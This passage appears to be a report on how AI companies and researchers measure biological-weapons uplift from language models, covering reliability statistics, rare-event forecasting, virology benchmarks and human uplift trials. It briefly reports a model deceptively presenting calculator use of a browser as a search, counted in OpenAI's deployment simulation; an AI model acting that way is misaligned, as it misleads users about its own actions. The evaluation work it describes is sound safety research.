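If a model always fails at a necessary step, its errors may offer some protection, because persistence alone won't get a novice past that step. The protection lasts only until the novice finds the answer elsewhere or a new model gets the step right, and then the chance of completing the task can rise suddenly.

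### Averages, best results and worst cases

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, but all 20 times on 10.9%.

All three numbers describe the same model, but they have different uses. The average best predicts the result of one ordinary request. The share solved at least once describes what a patient user who can recognise success could find. The share solved every time is closest to what matters for someone who must depend on the model without checking it. "Worst case" is ambiguous here because it could mean the model's worst result or, to an evaluator worried about misuse, the user's best result.

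The average can't be used to calculate the other two. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them, but it did so on 47.5%. Its average therefore combines a large group of tasks that it does reliably with others on which it often or always fails. Li and colleagues could measure this easily because software checked the final state of each booking or claim. Evaluators of long answers about biology would have to mark every attempt.

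Published evaluations mostly report averages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes average task success as the dominant measure for agents. Safety tests on people also report averages. In a virology trial included in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the card. Readers can't tell from that average alone whether any participant had no critical failures, which would matter most. Red teamers instead tend to report the best answer they obtained, often without saying how many attempts it took.

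Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring consistency separately from accuracy. They score each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the success rate over repeated runs, and average the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that always fails gets the top score, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability, which covers consistency, robustness and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. They exclude safety violations from the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a high average score.

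### When a test finds nothing

If a model gives no dangerous answer in 300 independent trials, the data still can't rule out a rate of about 1% by the usual 95% standard. At a true rate of 1%, the probability of seeing no dangerous answer in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after n trials with no event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n (the rule of three).

Medicine has long used this rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. Both questions also apply to model evaluations. If graders catch only half of the dangerous answers, the upper limit after 300 clean trials is about 2%. If all 300 trials repeated one question, the limit applies only to that question in that wording. If each trial used a different question, the limit applies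 to the average over the mix the evaluator drew from, and one question in the mix could still have a high rate.

Ruling out small rates takes many trials. To bring the upper limit down to one in ten million, an evaluator would need 30 million trials without an event.

### Forecasting from small tests

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions and then release it to users who may send billions of requests a day. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

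In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap by extrapolation. They first replaced the yes-or-no record for each test question with p, the probability that the question produces the unwanted output. A question with a p of 0.1% usually looks safe on one attempt, so a yes-or-no record would miss the risk.

Next they ranked the questions by p and studied the top of the list. In a test of 1,000 questions, the top one represents the riskiest 0.1%. Among 100,000 requests after release, users will probably send something from the riskiest 0.001%, which the test was too small to include. To estimate its p, Jones and colleagues converted each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that at the top of the range

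log(share of questions scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. They fitted a and b to the ten highest-scoring questions and extended the line to larger numbers of requests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

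The researchers tested the method on requests for harmful chemical and biological information, using larger sets of questions to stand in for deployment. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader comparison of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest question were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

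In that broader comparison, forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Most were within tenfold, so a minority must have missed by much more. The probabilities were small and the average absolute error was below 0.02, but a large relative error in a tiny probability still matters over billions of requests.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or one telling keyword, because calculating that takes little compute. A correct answer that was worded differently wouldn't count, and an answer containing the right keyword could still be useless by the rubrics graders apply to full answers. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for the keyword. Its forecasts were also accurate, though an answer can contain the keyword and still fall far short of expert level.

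The forecasts depend on only ten data points, so an unlucky test set can make them inaccurate. The deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and they did not check the extrapolation to billions of requests. They also assumed that the test questions come from the same mix as the questions users will send. People trying to misuse a model may change their questions as they learn what works, and the paper leaves that case to later research.

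The method is also limited as a measure of uplift because it forecasts whether an unwanted output will appear at least once. That is the right quantity when one output is enough to cause the harm. But when a task needs ten correct answers, one success among a billion requests may go to someone who has no use for it or who lacks the other nine.

### Later estimates and a check against real use

Much of the follow-up work in 2026 has tried to reduce the computation needed to measure rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain repeated sampling is computationally infeasible. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that two of the five open models they tested swapped places in a safety ranking after about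 1,000 answers per question, so a ranking based on one answer per question could have put the wrong model ahead. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) concentrates sampling on partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

These methods estimate rates on chosen questions, but OpenAI has also tried to predict rates in actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about its use of tools, and compared the predicted rates with those observed after release.

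OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its predicted rates of behaviours. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate, which is the dangerous direction. The simulation predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, which they expect to be able to fix. Overall, the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

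OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. This would not help if a new model's abilities attract new kinds of requests, because conversations with its predecessor don't contain them.

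## Tests with known answers, taken by models and by people using them

Marking free-form answers takes experts, or automated graders that experts have checked, and measuring a success rate multiplies the work. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, avoids most of this work because software can mark the answers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the published tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are also the only tests whose scores outsiders can easily compare between companies and over time.

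A benchmark score measures a model's performance, while uplift is the difference in performance between people with and without AI assistance, so the score is only a proxy for uplift. It is a much better proxy when it is low than when it is high.

### What a pass and a fail can show

A model that can't answer questions about hard laboratory problems is little help to someone stuck on one, so a failing score is evidence that the model is not dangerous. A passing score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a person would ask the right question, recognise the right answer and be able to act on it. Ho and Berg regard a poor score as a good sign and a strong one as "highly ambiguous".

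Some invented numbers show how uneven the inference is. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% suspicion that a model could give dangerous help. A dangerous model would pass the test 98% of the time, and a harmless one 50% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

P(dangerous, given a fail) = (0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 1%

P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

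A fail cuts the suspicion about twentyfold, while a pass doesn't even double it.

The reassurance depends on the 98%, the assumption that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass. That assumption can fail if the model refuses to answer questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did very well on the rest. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have put one of the most knowledgeable models among the lowest scorers, so SecureBio also reports scores that leave out refused questions. Those scores can mislead too, because the few questions a cautious model answers may not be typical of the test.

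### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with an image, cover practical virology lab work, especially working out why an experiment went wrong. The writers wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online, so they drew on tacit knowledge. A similar question about bicycle repair would be "What did the mechanic do wrong?", with a photograph of a patch that has lifted. The test excludes general laboratory methods and anything overtly hazardous.

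Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and none of the others. With five statements, a blind guess succeeds about once in 32 tries. Ho and Berg note that this format was harder for models than ordinary multiple choice or writing out an answer.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall and outperformed 94% of the experts, even within those specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or language models. The short time and strict marking partly explain their low average. Ho and Berg say the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement, so some official answers may be open to dispute. The result shows that o3 did better than most virologists on a hard written exam, but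 virologists at work could ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

The o3 result is now more than a year old, and later models have pulled further ahead.

| Test-taker | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | autumn 2026 | about 61% |

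GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same on this test and three related ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The newest figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that makes it harder to use shortcuts, such as guessing from the wording of the options. If the two versions are otherwise equally difficult, shortcuts can't account for much of its score on the original.

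The trend matters more than small differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of rare specialist knowledge, and SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct jump in biological ability. The score leaves out refusals and comes from a version with some safeguards switched off, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what a customer could get from it.

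### LAB-Bench and saturation

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broader and easier set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. It covers reading papers and figures, handling DNA sequences and finding faults in protocols. Ho and Berg consider it much less informative about weapons than the virology test. In the protocol questions, models must spot errors that FutureHouse inserted into published procedures. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg make a similar complaint about the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions often resemble a science quiz. Its designers built it mainly to study how to make models forget hazardous knowledge.

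By June 2025 both benchmarks were largely saturated, meaning that models scored so high that the tests could no longer show that a danger was absent. In the Bayes example, harmless models would then pass nearly as often as dangerous ones. If harmless models pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 20.5%, which hardly justifies running the test.

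Developers can get more use out of an old test by making it harder. OpenAI changed the LAB-Bench protocol questions from multiple choice to open-ended, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still lists that version among the biological tests. The change gives scores some room to rise again, but doesn't make the errors inserted into the protocols any more realistic.

People also disagree about when a test counts as saturated. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models called the virology test saturated because models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and it is implausible that more than half of the official answers were wrong. The two sides seem to have different uses of the test in mind. It could still rank models in 2025, and still can. But developers could no longer rule out danger by showing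 that their models scored below the expert average once models had passed it.

The average expert score is a convenient but somewhat arbitrary threshold. Nobody has shown that a model scoring just below it is harmless. A novice might gain a good deal from a model that knows half as much as a specialist if the alternative is a search engine and papers the novice can't follow.

### Do the questions measure weapons risk?

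Ho and Berg conclude that the tests companies were running in 2025 did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They give the virology test the most weight because it is difficult and targets tacit knowledge, but they are sceptical of inferring uplift from any test in this format.

Much of the doubt concerns obstacles that written questions don't measure. Some sceptics of the risk say the real obstacle is manual skill, which people acquire only through practice. Others say an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept both points in part. They reply that virologists discussing the risks do not treat manual skill as more important than the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. They cannot rule the risk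 out, and they think Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

They disagree with the sceptics about which obstacle stops people. If most would-be attackers fail for lack of knowledge, the rise from 44% to 61% on the virology test is worrying, but if they fail for lack of hands-on skill, even a model with a perfect score might change very little. More benchmark questions can't settle this, because a benchmark measures only knowledge.

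Some developers are trying to make the questions more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. Ordinary experiments can fail or give conflicting results, and their images are often ambiguous, which tests built from the tidy figures in published papers may miss. A model that can interpret messy data is more likely to be useful in the lab, but the test doesn't include people using the model.

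### Predicting results that nobody has published

Newer tests have begun to measure whether a model can contribute something new. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, divides its biological tests into those relevant to the company's "High" capability level, those relevant to its "Critical" level, and additional assessments included for information. Roughly, High covers help for people with some scientific background and few resources, and Critical covers help for well-resourced experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the more unusual tests.

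In Bio-Probe, a model reads the background and hypothesis of an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the results publicly. Because the answers were not online, this is a stronger defence against searching than careful question-writing. The drawback is that 21 results are too few for a precise score. If each result counted as one yes-or-no call, a model that got 15 right would have a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 86%, so it could be doing little better than guessing.

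In EUREKA-Bench, a model must devise a new computational method, such as one that predicts protein stability. The method's accuracy is checked against results the model has not seen, and its novelty is graded separately. Separate scores make sense because a model can reach high accuracy by copying a known method, or produce an original method that doesn't work. OpenAI included the test because scientific creativity might open dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. Unlike accuracy, novelty has no known answer, so scoring it raises the same problems as other tests that rely on graders' judgement.

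In a third test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project on its own, using harmless stand-in organisms. The project would take several weeks in reality and included designing the experiment, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it is most relevant to people who already have one. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift, which makes any score hard to act on.

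OpenAI also reports that two leading pandemic scientists tried to elicit sensitive ideas from a version of the model without its refusals. They found that it "shows weakness" in open-ended thinking about biological threats and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. Low results are the informative kind, but this one is narrow in scope. The scientists deliberately used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone at an early stage without specialised knowledge, and a specialist who steered the model might get further. None of the four exercises measures uplift in people.

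### Novices with and without models

Researchers can connect benchmark scores to people by having people take the benchmarks. A team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities did this with 57 novices, and published the results in February 2026 as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Some participants could use several language models. The others could use the internet but had to avoid AI, including the summaries that search engines now show.

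The novices were in two groups. Ten people without a science background, with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models from task to task, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without them. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single task.

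Four of the eight task sets came from SecureBio: the virology test, two related tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and World Class Biology, a test of rare expert knowledge. The others were LAB-Bench, a selection from a very hard general benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, a set of three coding tasks, and one long virology design task. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the design task. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

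The main models were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Unlike participants in earlier single-model studies, participants could compare answers from different models. They could also request one long report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web.

### From about 5% to about 17%

Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without them. This is an increase of about 12 percentage points, or a ratio of roughly 3.4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, like the 4.7 that AISI reported for its virology protocols, so describing it as "four times more accurate" overstates the change. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which matches the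 reported 17% apart from rounding. At the same 5% baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to accuracies from about 12% to about 27%.

The researchers also adjusted the 5% and 17% for variability. Most of the unadjusted scores they report for novices with models are higher. This table gives four cases where the paper reports scores for both groups.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
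|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| Human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

The gap probably arises because the adjusted figure describes a typical question, while the raw score averages over all questions. Suppose that novices with models have a 2% chance of answering a hard question correctly, 17% for a medium one and 80% for an easy one. Their average is 33%, well above their 17% chance on the medium question. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only the adjusted ones would underestimate how many questions the novices got right.

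On the virology test, novices with the internet scored 5.1% even with an hour and a half to search, not far above the 3% that blind guessing earns on a question with five statements. This supports SecureBio's claim that the answers are hard to find online. Because the baseline is so low, a moderate score with a model, 27.7%, produces a large ratio.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The gain was large on two of the three coding tasks, and both groups scored zero on the third.

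The long design task was the exception, where the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which they think turned the task from finding literature into interpreting it. If they are right, part of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding the right information quickly, and the uplift would be smaller for anyone who already had it. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from a single task with about 15 participants, and the instructions accidentally left out one required part.

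### Beating the experts, losing to the models

The researchers also had scores on four of the tests from experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with models outscored these experts on three of the four, including the virology test (27.7% to 22.2%) and the human pathogen test (41.3% to 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

These comparisons favour the novices, who had up to 90 minutes to answer a question, while experts had at most 30. Extra time alone can't explain the success of novices with models, because novices without models had the same 90 minutes and did badly. But the shorter limit may well have lowered the experts' scores, and experts with models would have been a more natural comparison. Written scores also omit much of what makes an expert useful in a laboratory.

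Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A novice who had copied the best model's answers would have scored much higher, but nobody had told the novices which model was best. About 83% of the participants' records mention checking what a model had said, and about half mention doubts about which model to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who checks a model's answers but can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones may replace some of the right ones.

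The pattern varied by test. On the human pathogen test, novices with models scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model's 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam they scored 27.8%, beating even the best model's 21.1%. The researchers suggest that back-and-forth between person and model is especially helpful on less structured problems. That is possible, but the selection had only 18 questions. A score of 27.8% corresponds to five right answers, and four would have given 22.2%, about level with the best model.

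A model's own score is therefore a poor estimate of what its users will achieve, and it isn't a reliable upper limit either. This also makes the study hard to update. The best virology score has risen from about 44% to 61% since mid-2025, when the models it tested were current. How much that improvement helps novices depends on how they use the newer models, which the score doesn't measure.

Participants with models were also far too confident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the group without models. A confident wrong answer loses one mark on a benchmark, but it can spoil every later step in a task that needs many right answers in a row.

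### How far the results can be trusted

The two cohorts were small and were treated differently, so the combined figure mixes two experiments. Ten people supplied nearly all the data on written questions, and only about two people attempted each question. The hundreds of answers show reasonably well how hard the questions are, but much less about how novices differ. Those ten people also alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one, and anything they learned from a model on one task could help them on the next task without one. That would make the measured uplift too small.

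Differences in effort could instead make the measured benefit of a model too large. All participants knew whether they had a model, because no placebo for a language model exists. Those doing the written tasks were mostly staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. The researchers point out that this left little reason to cheat. It also left little reason to keep trying without help, and the rules let people stop once they felt they were making no progress. A determined attacker with only the internet would probably try harder than an unmotivated control participant.

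The changing list of models seems to have mattered less. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. A few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. Since both groups could search the web, any leak probably raised the baseline and made the uplift look smaller. The SecureBio tests, where the gains were large, did not have this problem.

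The claim about safeguards is the weakest part of the paper. Its abstract says that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, but the researchers never asked them about this. Instead, a language model flagged any notes, written by participants after each task, that described a struggle with refusals. It flagged 10.4%, and the 89.6% is everyone else, including people who did not mention the subject. The published percentages fit counts out of 77, although the study had 57 participants, so people who worked on several task sets were probably counted more than once. The virology test also leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it contained less for the safeguards to block. The researchers conclude from this evidence that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. They would have needed to record which requests the models refused and what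 people did next to support that conclusion.

The main finding is better supported, because the gains are large and appear on nearly every set, and a lack of effort in the control group would have to be severe to produce them all. Every task took place on a computer, so the gains are in answering questions and writing code. The researchers describe whether these gains carry over to physical laboratories as an urgent open question. A laboratory trial with models of about the same age found no significant improvement in how many novices completed its core tasks.

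## Trials in which experts grade written plans

A person who can answer hard questions with a model's help may still be unable to plan a long piece of work. Several research groups have therefore asked people to write complete plans or laboratory protocols, some with a model and some with only the internet. Experts then score the plans and protocols without knowing which writers used a model.

Writing a plan requires skills that a benchmark doesn't test, such as making the parts fit together. But nobody carries out the plans, so each score is an expert's prediction of what would happen if someone did.

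Researchers usually report each group's average score as a share of the rubric's points. Some also count critical failures, which are mistakes that would each ruin the whole plan. A plan can score high despite a critical failure, as the tyre repair that left the glass in did.

### Two studies from 2024

In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams wrote plans using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Experts then rated how viable each plan was. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Amazon that also reviews earlier trials, reports that the RAND trial had 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference in viability (p = 0.64).

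A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. Here it was 0.64, so chance alone would produce such a difference nearly two times in three. The study therefore gives no good reason either to believe in an effect or to rule one out. A p-value of 0.64 also means that the difference was a little under half its standard error, the typical size of chance variation. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it includes a difference five times as large as the one RAND saw, and one three times as large in the opposite direction. With so few teams, the true interval is probably wider.

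Two features of the study also made an effect harder to detect. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. Plans from every group also had serious flaws, so a model could have improved some parts without making any plan viable. RAND's result is reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 did not turn ordinary teams into competent planners, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

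OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It included 50 biology experts and 50 students, with people in each group randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4. Some used a research version of the model that refused less. Graders scored written answers to a series of planning tasks, using ten-point scales for two of their measures. The table shows the average gain with the model.

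| Participants | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| 50 students | +0.25 | +0.41 |

The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students and twice as much completeness. That fits the idea that experts are better at spotting a model's errors. None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

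Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers run ten independent tests and the model has no effect on anything, the chance that at least one p-value falls below the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To address this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each would need a p-value below 0.5%. A difference would then have to reach about 2.8 standard errors to be significant, up from about 2, and a result with a p-value of 2% would no longer be significant.

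Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected in a newsletter post that the correction was too strict for a safety study and had made worrying results look reassuring. OpenAI had described the result as at most a mild uplift and had not claimed to show that there was no uplift.

Marcus makes the stronger argument about which error the study should have tried to avoid. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes missed effects more likely, and in a safety test a missed effect is usually the worse mistake. The correction is also stricter than necessary when measures tend to rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do. But dropping it would let a company or a critic search many outcomes for the one that suits them. Choosing a single main outcome in advance would have avoided both problems.

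All four averages in the table rose. If GPT-4 had made no difference, four independent averages would all rise about one time in 16. These four come from only two groups of people, so the chance is probably closer to one in four. The results suggest a small benefit but are too weak to establish it.

### Novices with Claude

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several later trials. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

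The Future of Life Institute, which compares the safety practices of AI companies, reports that the trial of the Claude 4 models used groups of 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contracting firms. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 2.53 times the control group's score, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.70 times. Since the Opus 4 group could not average more than 100% of the available points, the control group must have averaged less than 40%.

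These gains are much larger than those in the 2024 studies. Better models are a likely reason, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, recruited different people and used a different rubric, so comparing the trials doesn't measure how much the models improved between 2023 and 2025. With 8 to 10 people in a group, a few unusually good or bad plans could also change the ratio considerably.

Participants who used Claude scored higher and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures, which is better evidence of uplift than a higher score alone. Anthropic still calls text-based trials imperfect proxies for a real attempt.

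### Biologists with Claude

To test more advanced users, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence and had them write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which lists 18 possible critical failures. The figures below come from the system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models.

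| Model | People using it | Days allowed | Average score (maximum 1) | Average critical failures (maximum 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not given | not given | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | not given | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.67, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | about 0.64 | 4.3 |

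The changing deadlines make the models hard to compare, so in the card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic compares each group with a control group that had the same amount of time. People with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, and the ratio for Opus 4 was 1.82. Dividing each group's score by its ratio gives control scores of about 0.34 for Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Opus 4. If Anthropic had compared Opus 4.5 with the Opus 4 control group, the ratio would have been about 2.4, but part of that apparent benefit would have come from having two extra days.

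That difference could have changed the conclusion. Before the trial, Anthropic registered that it would treat either a ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. Opus 4.5's results were a ratio of 1.97, just short of the threshold, and an average of 5.8 critical failures, so neither criterion was met. But the trial had only 10 people with the model and 11 without, far too few to distinguish a true ratio of 1.97 from one of 2.1. Registering the threshold beforehand stopped Anthropic from choosing its interpretation afterwards, but the data couldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.

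Anthropic also changed its published figures for Opus 4.5. The model's own card gives an average score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, published three months later, gives 0.61 and 5.6 without explaining the change. If the control group's score stayed at 0.34, the lower score would reduce the ratio from 1.97 to about 1.8.

Opus 4.6 then appeared to do worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on both the score and the number of critical failures. A generally stronger model is unlikely to have become less helpful with this one task. Opus 4.6 users had three days instead of the four given to the Opus 4.5 group, and chance could easily explain the rest of the gap. If ten people are too few to show that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5, they are also too few to support much confidence in the gaps between other neighbouring rows of the table.

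### A threshold that moved

In the same card, Anthropic lowered one of its thresholds from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. The group using the model would now have to average fewer than 1.8 before the company treated the result as notable. After consulting experts, Anthropic had concluded that the lower number better reflected the obstacles people meet when they carry out a complex protocol in a laboratory.

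The change first mattered in the next trial. Anthropic reports 4.3 critical failures for people using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which would have met the old threshold but falls well short of the new one.

A calculation supports the stricter number. If the 18 critical failures are equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 means that each has a 25% chance of occurring, and a protocol's chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. At an average of 1.8, each failure has a 10% chance, and the chance of avoiding them all rises to 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The old threshold would therefore have indicated danger when almost no protocol could work. At the 4.3 that Mythos Preview's users averaged, the chance of avoiding all 18 is about 0.7%.

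If failures cluster in the weakest protocols, more people will write a protocol with no critical failures than this calculation suggests. In this trial, however, nobody produced a protocol that would have worked as written. Anthropic reports that the best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures, and that all but two participants had at least four. Mythos Preview, the newer model, improved the typical protocol but not the best one.

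Changing a threshold as models approach it still has a drawback. An early warning should come before the danger, so 4.5 may have been a reasonable threshold for one even if it was a poor measure of success. Keeping the old threshold as a warning and adding the new one as a sign of serious capability would have let readers follow the trend.

The trial of Mythos Preview had just six people in its internet-only group. They averaged about 0.37, against about 0.64 for people with the model, and Anthropic describes the difference as significant. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for PhD-level biologists using it. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, much as the novices in the benchmark study often scored below the models they used.

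### Ideas that nobody has published

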